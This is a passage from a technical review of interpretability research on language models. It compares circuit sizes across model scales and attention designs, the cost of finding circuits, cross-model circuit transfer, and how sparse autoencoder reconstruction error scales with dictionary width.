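Larger models tended to have larger circuits. The correlation between model size and circuit size was 0.9 for one task and between 0.6 and 0.72 for the other three. The comparison included at most six model sizes, so only the 0.9 correlation is clearly more than chance. Tigges and colleagues caution that they tested only tasks that small models can do, and that harder tasks may allow a greater variety of solutions.

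Model size seems to matter less than model family. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) compares how models from 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters do the indirect object identification (IOI) task, using a score for how well their internal representations agree. The score averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, and 0.13 between the two.

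Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, held size roughly constant and varied the family by comparing Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, which has 7 billion parameters but uses only about one billion for any token. On the indirect object identification (IOI) task, disabling the heads that attend to the previous token cut Pythia's accuracy by 82 percentage points but raised OLMo's by 6. OLMo depended most on S-inhibition heads, and OLMoE on name movers. Across four tasks, no two combinations of task and model relied on the same type of head to a similar degree.

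Pythia's name movers matter, but another route can compensate when they are disabled, much as the backup heads do in GPT-2 small. Xu found that disabling the name movers alone slightly improved Pythia's accuracy, which seems to contradict Tigges and colleagues. But disabling them together with the S-inhibition heads lowered accuracy by 53 points and made the model prefer the wrong name.

Even models with the same architecture and training data can differ in how many attention heads they need for a task. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-2 small and five models of the same design that differed from one another only in random seed. In each model, they tested all 16,384 combinations of the 14 most influential heads by replacing the heads' activations with ones from another prompt and checking whether the answer changed to match. All six models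 were at least 98.9% accurate. GPT-2 small needed three heads to carry the answer, and each of the others needed two. Under a stricter threshold, models that differed only in seed needed two or three. A gap of one or two heads between a small model and a large one may therefore have nothing to do with size.

Evidence from models above 10 billion parameters is scarce and mostly shallow. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports that what it calls retrieval-transition heads also appear in a 32-billion-parameter and a 42-billion-parameter model. But its maps of these two models show the 50 top-scoring heads, which could be picked out in any model, so the maps alone don't establish that retrieval-transition heads reappear.

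### Does the attention design matter more than size?

*Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) argues that large models can be easier to analyse than small ones if they have the right kind of attention. In standard multi-head attention, which Pythia uses, each head has its own queries, keys and values. In grouped-query attention, which Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models use, several heads keep separate queries but share one set of keys and values to save memory.

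Venkatesh disabled heads one after another, starting with the most important, and counted how many it took to do 80% damage to a task.

| Model | Query heads per key-value set | IOI | Induction | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 1 | 5 | More than 20 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1 | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1 | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 7 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
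| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The smallest Pythia could not do the induction task in the first place, so its figure there means little. The recall column covers only facts that every model in the family knew. When Venkatesh tested each model on all the facts it knew, the count for Pythia-6.9B fell from 93 to 4. (For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the paper's text gives eight ablations for recall, while its table gives one.)

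Venkatesh concludes that attention design predicts a circuit's concentration better than model size does. Since most frontier models use grouped-query attention or something like it, they may be easier to analyse than people assume. Pythia's IOI count has no upward trend, which shows that circuits need not spread out as models grow. The evidence that attention design is the cause is much weaker.

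Venkatesh acknowledges that the two families also differ in training data, tokeniser and training recipe. Separating these causes would require a pair of models that differ only in their attention. Xu's comparison of Pythia 1B with OLMo 1B shows how much models of similar size from two families can differ on the same task.

The counts are also in different units, because disabling a shared set of keys and values disrupts every query head that uses it. If each ablation worked this way, the six in Qwen2.5-7B disabled up to 42 of its 784 query heads, compared with 28 of 1,024 in Pythia-6.9B. In the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen, the figure is up to 36 of 336, compared with 22 of 384 in Pythia-1.4B. By this measure, the grouped design has no advantage on induction at these sizes. It has none on IOI either, where one ablation disables six or seven query heads and Pythia needs two to five, but the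 large gap in factual recall remains.

But much of the recall result comes from layer 0, the first layer. In the two larger Qwen models, disabling all the attention heads in layer 0 removed 97% and 93% of recall accuracy, and the most important single head for both recall and IOI was in that layer. Everything later in the model depends on layer 0, so damage there may prevent the model from processing its input properly, whatever the task. Venkatesh's control for IOI was a random head from the middle of the model. A fairer control would be to disable another head in layer 0, or to measure the effect on an unrelated task.

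When Xu disabled random heads in the early layers of OLMo 1B, its accuracy at continuing sequences fell by an average of 57.5 points, compared with 81 when Xu disabled the heads chosen for the task. Most of the apparent effect therefore did not depend on choosing the right heads. This concern does not apply to the smallest Qwen on IOI, because its critical head is in the last layer, but that is only one model.

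*Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) also reports a difference between multi-head and grouped-query attention. Disabling the single most influential head changed 43% to 63% of answers in the models it lists as multi-head, and 20% in those it lists as grouped-query. However, it lists the two Qwen2.5 models as multi-head when they use grouped-query attention. With that corrected, grouped-query models range from 20% to 63%, and the contrast disappears.

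### The cost of a search

Finding a whole circuit means testing connections as well as components. A head can send information to any head in a later layer, so a model with L layers of H heads has

H² × L(L − 1)/2

head-to-head connections between layers. In GPT-2 small, with 12 layers of 12 heads, this comes to 144 × 66 = 9,504. In Chinchilla it is 4,096 × 3,160, or about 12.9 million. These figures leave out the MLP blocks, and they treat a head's query, key and value inputs as one.

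Patching connections one at a time requires a separate run of the model for each connection. Chinchilla has about 1,360 times as many connections as GPT-2 small, and each run takes roughly 565 times as much compute, if compute is proportional to the number of parameters. A full search of Chinchilla would therefore take about 770,000 times as much compute.

Gradient methods estimate the effects instead of measuring each one. For a connection from component u to component v, the estimate is

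effect ≈ (u′ − u) · ∂m/∂v

where u is the component's output on the normal prompt, u′ is its output on the corrupted one, m is the measure of performance, and ∂m/∂v is how sensitive that measure is to small changes in what v reads. Two forward runs supply u and u′ for every component, and one backward pass supplies all the sensitivities. Three passes can thus score all 12.9 million connections.

The estimate assumes that the model responds linearly, which it often does not. A refinement called integrated gradients averages the sensitivity over several points between the normal and corrupted inputs. This takes more passes, but the number does not grow with the size of the model. Tigges and colleagues used this version because patching, though more accurate, was too slow for so many snapshots. Each pass still takes more compute in a larger model, so they left out the Pythia models with 6.9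 and 12 billion parameters.

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei et al., 2026) presents a way to find circuits without a backward pass. The method records activations and uses sparse regression to predict later components from earlier ones. On a benchmark of mostly small transformers with known circuits, it took 16.3 seconds per case, compared with 49.1 for integrated gradients, and got about as many connections wrong (3.16 against 2.98 on average).

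Regression finds only correlations. In GPT-2 small, it linked a feature for words such as "himself" to one for hunger and thirst, probably because the two often occur together in the text. It can find candidates with little computation, but someone still has to check them by intervention. None of these methods explains what the components do, either. To find out in Chinchilla, researchers looked at attention patterns, formed guesses and rewrote prompts.

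### Predicting a large model's circuit from a small one

If a small model's circuit told researchers where to look in a large one, they could avoid much of the search. Most direct circuit searches still stop at about 8 billion parameters, according to Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, who tried this shortcut. They give every head and MLP block in the small model an importance score, and put the scores in a list s. A matrix W then converts the list into predicted scores for the larger model:

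ŝ = sW

During the training of W, each component's activation is a mix of its activations on a normal prompt and a corrupted prompt, and a higher predicted score gives the normal prompt more weight. Training adjusts W to bring the output close to that of the intact model while keeping as few components as possible. This requires many runs of the large model, so it saves work only if the same W can be used for several tasks.

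The table shows their best results on multiple-choice questions. Each score is faithfulness averaged over circuits of different sizes. An untrained random W scores 0.25 (0.28 for the last pair). The last column subtracts this random score from both the transferred and the direct result before dividing.

| Models | Transferred circuit | Direct search | Share recovered, as reported | Share recovered above random |
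|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, 1B to 3B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 103% | 105% |
| Llama-3, 1B to 8B | 0.51 | 1.02 | 50% | 34% |
| Llama-3, 3B to 8B | 0.46 | 1.02 | 45% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B to 1.5B | 0.30 | 1.07 | 28% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B to 3B | 0.37 | 1.13 | 33% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B to 3B | 0.33 | 1.13 | 29% | 6% |

The first row looks like a complete success because the direct search did unusually badly on the 3-billion-parameter Llama. The transferred circuit for the 8-billion-parameter model scored slightly higher than the one for the 3-billion-parameter model. In Qwen2.5, transfer barely beat a random matrix for two of the three pairs.

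Some information carries over in Llama. When Shao and colleagues scrambled the small model's scores, the result for the first pair fell from 0.48 to 0.27, so the method depends on information about which small-model components matter. On a set of easy science questions, though, scrambled scores reached 0.40, compared with 0.54 for the best transfer.

Usama and Chang compared the activations of models from eight families on 800 reasoning problems, using a measure from 0 to 1 of how similarly two models arrange the same inputs. They divided each model at the first layer where a simple classifier could predict from the activations whether the answer would be right. The average similarity was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. They conclude that findings about how models process their input should transfer between families, while findings about later reasoning probably won't.

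The paper's control experiment undermines the first half of this claim. Untrained networks with random weights scored 0.864, while the trained models averaged 0.612 in the same comparison. A high score can therefore come from the shared transformer design and does not show that two models learned the same circuits.

### One task, several circuits

All these comparisons assume that a model has one circuit per task. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) tested this assumption in GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. One experiment mixed two tasks that Llama handles differently, adding numbers and remembering which object is in which box. The standard search returned a single circuit that scored 0.92 for faithfulness on the first task and 0.70 on the second, at least as well as separate circuits for each task. High faithfulness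 therefore does not show that a circuit is a single mechanism.

They then wrote variants of the same task, for example with three people instead of two, or in the passive voice. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on the others. Of the 136 pairs of variants, 43 had circuits that transferred in both directions, 86 in only one and 7 in neither. A one-way transfer can mean that one mechanism contains the other, so the 86 pairs are weaker evidence of separate mechanisms than the 7. In Qwen, the circuit for recalling the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that variant, but this fell to 0.27 when the question was about the eighth object.

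In GPT-2 small, none of the seven pairs of IOI variants transferred in both directions, compared with one in Llama and two in Qwen. Explanations that fail when the prompt changes are thus at least as common in GPT-2 small, where researchers developed the method, as in Llama and Qwen, so the problem with random letters in Chinchilla need not be caused by the model's size.

In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a circuit for each prompt to learn how such circuits differ. GPT-2 small's circuits for indirect object identification (IOI) fell into two groups, according to which name came first. The name mover head at layer 9, head 9 worked in both groups but received different signals. Earlier heads marked the correct name as the second item of a pair when it came second, but relied on vaguer cues about parallel structure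 when it came first. In Pythia-160M, the circuits fell into groups according to the wording of the sentence instead.

The method also allows a rough comparison across sizes. Gemma-2 2B is about 20 times as large as GPT-2 small, but its IOI circuits had about as many components (an average of 87, compared with 85). The signals between those components were harder to describe in the larger model. Franco and colleagues had a language model write a short description of each signal, then tested whether the description picked out the contexts where the signal was strong. The descriptions passed for 63% of signals in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. The 13-point gap between the first two models, which are close in size, means that model family accounts for some of the decline. With only one larger model, we can't tell how much of the rest is due to size.

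## How much of a large model do sparse autoencoders leave unexplained, and what would the rest cost?

The circuit searches described so far work with whole attention heads and MLP blocks, and researchers still have to find out what each one does. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) break a model's activations into smaller parts. An SAE is a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions and reconstructs each activation vector from a few of them. If models store features in superposition, those directions should be the features. Researchers can train an SAE on a model of any size, as long as they can record its activations, and can measure the error between each activation vector and its reconstruction.

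### How an SAE works

An SAE takes one activation vector x at a time, usually from the residual stream at a single layer.

1. The encoder multiplies x by a matrix, adds a bias to each result and replaces negative numbers with zero: z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc). The list z has one entry for each latent, and there are many more latents than x has dimensions.
2. Almost all the entries of z should be zero. The latents with positive entries are the active ones, and together they make up the sparse code for x.
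3. The decoder has a direction dᵢ for each latent i. It multiplies each direction by that latent's entry in z, adds the results together and adds a constant vector: x̂ = Σ zᵢdᵢ + b_dec.
4. Training adjusts the encoder and the decoder to lower the loss ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ zᵢ‖dᵢ‖.

The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on each active latent in proportion to its strength, scaled by a coefficient λ that the researcher sets. If λ is zero, the SAE can use thousands of latents for every vector, and the code is no easier to read than x itself. If λ is very high, the loss is lowest when every latent is zero. The penalty includes the length ‖dᵢ‖ because otherwise the SAE could halve every zᵢ and double every dᵢ, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

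The encoder cancels small amounts of interference between features, as the negative bias did in the output step of the pentagon network. But that network received the features as input, whereas an SAE receives only the compressed vectors and has to learn the feature directions.

The sparsity penalty pushes every zᵢ towards zero, including those that should be large, so the reconstructions come out too small. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) avoided this with TopK, which keeps the k largest entries of z and sets the rest to zero. The loss is then just the reconstruction error. TopK also fixes the number of active latents, which makes it easier to compare SAEs of different widths. A third design, JumpReLU, gives each latent its own threshold, below which it stays at zero.

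Researchers usually report a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error as unexplained variance. They divide the error by the error from always guessing the average activation, so 0% is a perfect reconstruction and 100% is no better than guessing the average.

### From one layer to GPT-4

Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) showed that an SAE could find latents with clear meanings in a one-layer transformer. The latents matched fairly shallow properties of text, such as Arabic script, DNA sequences, or the nouns likely to follow "the" in a passage about biology. A major concern at the time was that the method would not scale feasibly to the best models. Eight months later, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) reported in *Scaling Monosemanticity* that the method had worked on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. They trained three SAEs on the residual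 stream halfway through the model.

| Dictionary width | Dead latents | Live latents, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

A latent counts as dead if it is never active over 10 million tokens. The last step in the table made the dictionary eight times as wide but produced only about four times as many live latents. All three SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance, with an average of fewer than 300 latents active per token.

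Many of the latents from Sonnet were far more abstract than those from the one-layer model. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in photographs, although the SAE's training data contained only text. Another responded to many kinds of bug in Python, C and Scheme, such as misspelled variables and division by zero, but not to a typo in an English sentence. When Templeton and colleagues forced this latent to three times its normal maximum on bug-free code, the model continued with an error message. The method therefore found interpretable latents in a production model as it had in the one-layer model, and some of them affected behaviour in the way their descriptions suggested. Anthropic did not publish Sonnet's size, and the two studies examined different parts of their models, so we can't tell from them whether the share of unexplained variance had grown.

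A few weeks later OpenAI published a 16-million-latent SAE for GPT-4. Gao and colleagues trained it on activations from 40 billion tokens, taken five-sixths of the way through the model. Only 7% of its latents were dead, which the researchers credited to two changes. They started the encoder as a transposed copy of the decoder, so that each latent at first responded to the same direction it wrote. They also added a small extra loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones miss. In tests without such measures, up to 90% of latents died. Better training thus largely solved a problem that had looked serious in the largest Sonnet dictionary.

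### Concepts the model knew and the dictionary lacked

Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but the 34-million-latent SAE had latents for only about 60% of them. Templeton and colleagues gave the model a prompt ending in each borough's name, took the five latents that responded most strongly to the last token, and had the model write a description of each latent. A person then judged whether any of the descriptions identified the borough.

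The more often a concept appears in text, the more likely it is to have its own latent. The researchers checked between 100 and 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. In all three dictionaries, a concept had a 50% chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. With 12 million live latents, that is a little less than once in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need around a billion live latents for the same chance.

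A sparse autoencoder can capture a concept without having a single latent for it. For example, a latent for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York state would together identify New York City, but someone searching the dictionary for New York City would not find it as one latent.

Unexplained variance is an average over all tokens, so a dictionary could lack every concept that appears once in a billion tokens and still get almost the same score. Wider dictionaries pick up rarer concepts, so these concepts are missing because the dictionary is too narrow. This doesn't show whether a wider dictionary would also remove the unexplained variance.

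### The scaling law

Gao and colleagues trained SAEs of many widths on GPT-4 until they stopped improving, and fitted a curve to the errors. With n for the width and k for the number of active latents, the share of variance left unexplained is

L(n,k) = A(k) n^(−α(k)) + B(k)

The reducible part of the unexplained variance falls as a power law in dictionary width, with exponent α. The rest, B, is a floor that does not depend on width. Halving the reducible part requires multiplying the width by 2^(1/α), which is 32 if α is 0.2 and 1,024 if α is 0.1. If an SAE leaves 30% of the variance unexplained and the floor is 20%, halving the reducible part lowers the total only to 25%, and with an α of 0.1 this takes a dictionary 1,024 times as wide.

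The published coefficients for GPT-4 give an α of 0.16 with 32 active latents and 0.22 with 128. They imply the following shares of unexplained variance.

| Dictionary width | 32 active latents | 128 active latents |
|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 42% | 34% |
| 16.8 million | 30% | 23% |
| 1 billion | 25% | 20% |
| 1 trillion | 22% | 18% |
| Floor | 20% | 18% |

The rows from 16.8 million upwards are extrapolations. OpenAI could not afford to train its largest SAE until it stopped improving, so the researchers left it out of the series. Even so, the table shows that widening the dictionary helps relatively little. Going from 32 to 128 active latents at 16.8 million helps more than making the dictionary 60 times as wide. It also makes explanations longer, because four times as many latents are involved in every token. The number of active latents can also be too high. In GPT-2 small, whose residual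 stream has 768 dimensions, SAEs with 512 active latents learned many latents that were active much of the time and were noticeably harder to interpret.

Returns are also slow outside GPT-4. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) applied SAEs to vectors that summarise the abstracts of scientific papers and found exponents from 0.12 to 0.18. As with GPT-4, the exponent rose with the number of active latents.

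Gao and colleagues were surprised that their curve fitted much better with a floor. In principle there should be none, because an SAE with an unlimited dictionary could give every possible activation its own latent and rebuild it perfectly with k = 1, though such a dictionary would explain nothing. They guess that activations are a mixture of more and less structured parts, and that the least structured parts are close to random noise. When they trained SAEs on pure noise with 768 dimensions, they got an exponent of 0.04, compared with about 0.26 for real activations from GPT-2 small. At 0.04, halving the error takes a dictionary about 34 million times as wide, so the decline would look flat over any range of widths that people can train. B is probably best read as the part of the error that width reduces too slowly to notice.

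### The same SAE scores 98.2% and 10%

Unexplained variance treats all errors of a given size alike, but some matter more to the model than others. A more direct test is to replace the real activations with the SAE's reconstructions, let the rest of the model run on them, and see how much worse it predicts the next token. The usual score is "loss recovered":

(loss with activations set to zero − loss with the SAE) / (loss with activations set to zero − loss of the intact model)

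The 16-million-latent SAE scored 98.2% on GPT-4, but Gao and colleagues put this number in a footnote because they think the measure is misleading. It compares the loss added by the SAE with the loss added by setting the residual stream to zero, which damages the model so badly that even a poor reconstruction scores well. They preferred to measure how much compute it would take to train a language model that predicts as well as GPT-4 does with the SAE inserted, which was 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

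A hypothetical example shows how an SAE can recover nearly all of the loss and still set a model back by a large factor in training compute. If the intact model has a loss of 2.00 and zeroing the residual stream raises it to 12.00, an SAE that recovers 98.2% of the difference gives a loss of 2.18. That rise of 0.18 is small compared with 10.00, but the loss of language models falls so slowly as training compute grows that getting from 2.18 to 2.00 could easily take ten times as much compute. The curve also flattens as models improve, so the same rise in loss corresponds to a larger multiple of compute in a stronger model. The percentage of loss recovered doesn't account for this, so it is a poor way to compare SAEs on small and large models.

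The 10% figure does not mean that the SAE preserved a tenth of GPT-4's knowledge or features. Its accuracy depends on the estimate of how GPT-4's loss falls with compute, and it comes from inserting one SAE at one layer. Tracing a computation from input to output requires reconstructions at many layers, and their errors can accumulate.

None of these scores requires anyone to understand the latents. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), a summary for general readers, acknowledges that many latents were active with no clear pattern and that there was no good way to check an interpretation. Gao and colleagues tested how well GPT-2 small would predict using only what they could explain. They described each latent as a set of short token patterns, computed its activity from those patterns alone, and ran the model with the computed values. The model predicted better than one limited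 to pairs of neighbouring tokens, which is a weak baseline. So the share of a model that SAEs "explain" is an upper limit on the share that people understand through them.

### What is in the error?

If the missing variance came only from features that the SAE had not yet learned, a wide enough dictionary would capture it. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tested this in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, using openly available SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted a linear map on 150,000 activations to predict the error vector x − x̂ from the activation x, then tested it on 97,000 others.

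The map predicted between 15% and 72% of the variation in the error vectors, depending on the SAE, and about half in a typical case. This means SAEs consistently miss much the same directions. The size of the error was even easier to predict than its direction. Large SAEs also did badly on mostly the same tokens as small ones, so a small SAE's errors can be used to predict fairly well where a large one will fail.

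Engels and colleagues then split the unexplained variance into a linear part, which the map can predict, and a nonlinear part, which it cannot. They reasoned that features still waiting for a latent must be in the linear part, because in the middle layers only that part shrank as the dictionary widened. The curve in *Decomposing the dark matter of sparse autoencoders* for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with about 60 active latents, is

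unexplained share = 0.186 + 2.708 × n^(−0.317)

and the nonlinear part stays at 0.122 for every width. An SAE with 16,384 latents therefore leaves about 31% unexplained, and one with a million leaves 22%. Of those 22 percentage points, further widening would eventually remove about three. Twelve are nonlinear, and the other six or so are linear but remain at any width. At this layer and this sparsity, most of what is left is a limit of the method, and only a small part is a shortage of latents.

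The evidence that the nonlinear part of the error is different in kind is weaker. The researchers trained a new SAE on each part. The SAE for the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its latents scored about five points lower on an automated test of interpretability. Both differences fit the theory, but neither is large. A third result is more persuasive. When the researchers kept the dictionary but chose the active latents with a slower and better search, the total error fell by 3% to 5% and the nonlinear part was almost unchanged, so a weak encoder is not the main cause of the nonlinear error.

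The nonlinear part of the error stayed flat as the dictionary grew only in the middle layers. At the other layers the researchers examined, it fell somewhat, although there were too few SAEs to be sure. It fell at every layer when more latents were active. The nonlinear part also matters to the model's predictions. When the researchers put each part of the error back into the model, the predictions improved roughly in proportion to that part's size.

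One early concern about SAE errors has weakened. In 2024 Wes Gurnee found that these errors damaged a model's predictions more than random errors of the same size. According to Engels and colleagues, later work found no such difference when the random errors pointed from one real activation towards another, and so stayed in directions the model uses.

### Curved surfaces

The remaining error may arise because activations lie on curved surfaces. An SAE reconstructs an activation by adding up a few fixed directions, so each set of active latents covers a flat patch. The patch fits well where it touches the surface, but the gap grows with the square of the distance from that point. More latents allow smaller patches, and the number needed depends on the surface's dimension. In a simplified picture, halving the width of the patches takes 16 times as many latents on a four-dimensional surface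 and 65,536 times as many on a sixteen-dimensional one.

Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, looked for signs of this in 844 SAEs that Google DeepMind had released for Gemma 2, covering all 26 layers of the 2-billion-parameter model and all 42 layers of the 9-billion-parameter one. For each layer, the researchers estimated the exponent α and separately measured the number of dimensions and the curvature of the surface that the activations form. Curvature alone accounted for 93% of the variation in α between the layers of the larger model. Curvature and dimension together predicted α for held-out blocks of neighbouring layers better than any formula based on depth.

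Dimension and curvature rise and fall together in real models, so Zaher and colleagues also made 150 artificial surfaces on which they could vary each one separately. On these surfaces, dimension mostly determined how fast the error fell as the SAE got wider, and curvature mostly determined how much error was left at the largest width. SAEs reconstructed the completely flat surfaces almost perfectly. This is good evidence that curvature can produce what looks like an error floor.

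For Gemma itself, the evidence for a floor is weaker. Most layers have SAEs of only two widths, which isn't enough to distinguish a floor from a slow decline, so the researchers could fit a floor at only six layers, three in each model. The floors were higher where curvature and dimension were higher, but with three layers per model that could easily be chance. The amount of training also varied with SAE width, which could have changed the shape of the curves. The researchers leave open whether the floor would remain with unlimited width.

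### Model size and layer depth are separate problems

Gemma's error is highest around the middle layers, lower after that, and high again at the very end. The exponent starts high, drops in the middle layers and peaks about five-sixths of the way through. The pattern is different in Qwen3-1.7B, where *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that reconstructing the residual stream damaged the model's predictions most in layers 2 to 4 and less in later ones. Comparing an SAE from an easily reconstructed layer of a small model with one from a hard layer of a large model would therefore exaggerate the effect of size.

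The cleanest evidence that model size matters comes from OpenAI, where Gao and colleagues held other conditions fairly constant. They trained SAEs on a series of models that differed in size but shared GPT-4's architecture and training setup, always at the same relative depth and with 32 active latents. Larger models needed wider dictionaries to reach the same error. Their scaling exponent was also worse, so each doubling of the width reduced the error less.

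Fixing the number of active latents at 32 may have made the larger models look worse. If a larger model uses more features at each token, 32 latents cover a smaller share of them. We can't tell from the experiment how much of the extra error would disappear if the number of active latents grew with the model.

Comparisons between model families are less clear. Zaher and colleagues got exponents for both Gemma models within about 0.03 of GPT-4's 0.18, measured five-sixths of the way through the model with 50 active latents. If only size mattered, the Gemma models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, should have had clearly higher exponents than GPT-4. But the Gemma estimates assume no floor, which lowers them, and they come from a different type of SAE, so OpenAI's comparison within one family deserves more weight.

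### What the rest would cost

The compute needed to train an SAE is roughly proportional to its width multiplied by the number of training tokens. Templeton and colleagues reason that a feature must appear some fixed number of times in the training data for an SAE to learn it, so the number of tokens should grow in proportion to the width, and compute with the square of the width. Going from 12 million live latents to a billion, enough for concepts that appear once in a billion tokens, would then take about 7,000 times as much compute. Gao and colleagues found that on GPT-4 the tokens needed grew more slowly, as the width to the power of 0.65. At that rate, the same increase would take about 1,500 times as much compute. They point out that this trend cannot continue forever, because each latent would eventually get almost no training.

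OpenAI thought a full map of a frontier model's concepts might take billions or even trillions of latents, and expected this to be difficult even with its improved methods. An SAE has two matrices, each with one number for every pairing of a latent with a dimension of the residual stream. With a billion latents and 10,000 dimensions, an SAE for a single layer would have 20 trillion parameters.

OpenAI's researchers also fitted the error directly to the compute spent on training the SAE:

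unexplained share = 0.09 + 0.056 × C^(−0.084)

where C is that compute as a fraction of GPT-4's pretraining. If the curve held all the way to C = 1, an SAE that cost as much to train as GPT-4 would still leave about 15% of the variance at one layer unexplained. This extrapolates far beyond the SAEs they trained. They also warn that comparing errors across widths is not quite fair, because a wider dictionary makes low error easier to reach without making the latents any better. Both problems are reasons not to trust the exact figure, but the expense is hard to avoid on any of these estimates.

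Covering every layer multiplies the number of SAE parameters. Google DeepMind released two sizes of SAE for every layer of Gemma 2 2B, the wider with 65,536 latents. One SAE of that width for the residual stream at each of the 26 layers adds up to about 7.9 billion parameters, several times as many as the model has. For Gemma 2 9B, with 131,072 latents at each of 42 layers, the total is about 39 billion.

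Public collections of SAEs save other researchers the expense of training their own. Gemma Scope, for Gemma 2, and Llama Scope, for Llama 3.1 8B, both appeared in 2024. Google DeepMind has since released Gemma Scope 2, and Qwen-Scope covers Qwen3 models. A team at Alibaba (He et al.) trained another set for Qwen3 models tuned to follow instructions. They used 14 Nvidia H20 chips but don't report the total computing time. On the smallest model, dictionaries of 65,536 latents restored the model's predictions from attention outputs less reliably than dictionaries of 16,384. They suspect that the wider dictionary split stable features into less consistent fragments.

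Recent SAEs on models of this size miss about as much as the earlier ones. In *Size Doesn't Matter*, Naihin and Stambler (2026) trained an SAE with 65,536 latents on a middle layer of Qwen3-8B. It explained 77% of the variance with an average of 80 active latents, compared with about 73% with 60 active on the curve for Gemma 2 9B at the same width. The Qwen SAE also scored above 99% on a measure of how well it preserves the model's loss, which again makes it look much better than the unexplained variance does. Only about a fifth of its latents had descriptions that let a language model predict when they would be active.

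The 77% figure hides a severe failure on the quarter of tokens with the longest activation vectors. The standard SAE's reconstructions of those vectors were 9.5 times as long as the originals, so guessing the average would have been far better. A plain average over all tokens would then be well below zero, so the 77% must come from a calculation that gives those tokens little weight. Zaher and colleagues also trimmed the most extreme tokens from their averages, so their curves provide little information about this kind of failure.

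Naihin and Stambler trace the problem to the encoder. It scores each latent by multiplying the length of the input vector x by how well x lines up with the latent's direction, although the model mostly discards the length before each block reads the vector. Long vectors therefore activate latents that match them poorly. Scoring mainly by direction fixed the worst reconstructions and produced latents that matched human concepts more often, but the overall share of explained variance stayed at 77%. Making the standard dictionary three times as wide did not help. The share of dead latents rose from 77.4% to 89.4%, so the wider dictionary had only about 40% more live latents. Their main SAE had no dead latents, which suggests that the high rates come from the training setup and that wide dictionaries need not have so many.

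Cost already limits SAE coverage in models much smaller than frontier models. He and colleagues trained SAEs at every layer of the Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on the residual stream and on the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks. For the 8-billion-parameter model, they have so far covered only the residual stream in the first nine layers.

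## Do the features stay the same when the dictionary grows?

Wider sparse autoencoders (SAEs) find rarer concepts, but each width is trained separately, so the latents of a narrow dictionary may not reappear in a wide one. If they don't, a researcher who reports that a model has a feature for some concept may be describing one particular dictionary more than the model.

Researchers first noticed the problem as feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one broad latent with several narrower ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) cites an example from Anthropic's one-layer transformer. A small dictionary had one latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters. A larger one had three, for letters in base64 text, digits, and stretches that encode readable text. *A Testable Theory of Atomic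 Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) cites a similar case in Claude 3 Sonnet. A smaller dictionary had a broad San Francisco latent, while the 34-million-latent dictionary had a cluster of similar directions for the Golden Gate Bridge, Alcatraz, the Presidio and other places in the city.

### Splitting and absorption

Some splitting is harmless. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied it with a task where the right answer is always known, naming the first letter of a word. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the activations of Gemma 2 2B and looked for SAE latents that detected the same letter. In one dictionary, "starts with L" had split into one latent for lowercase l and another for capital L. Using both instead of one raised the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, by about 0.08. Further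 latents added less than 0.01 each, so the two covered the concept about as well as the dictionary could.

The results for the letter S were worse. One latent seemed to detect words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but it did not activate on "short", which the model can spell correctly. A latent for "short" activated instead. Chanin and colleagues call this absorption, because the narrow latent has taken over a case that the general one would otherwise detect.

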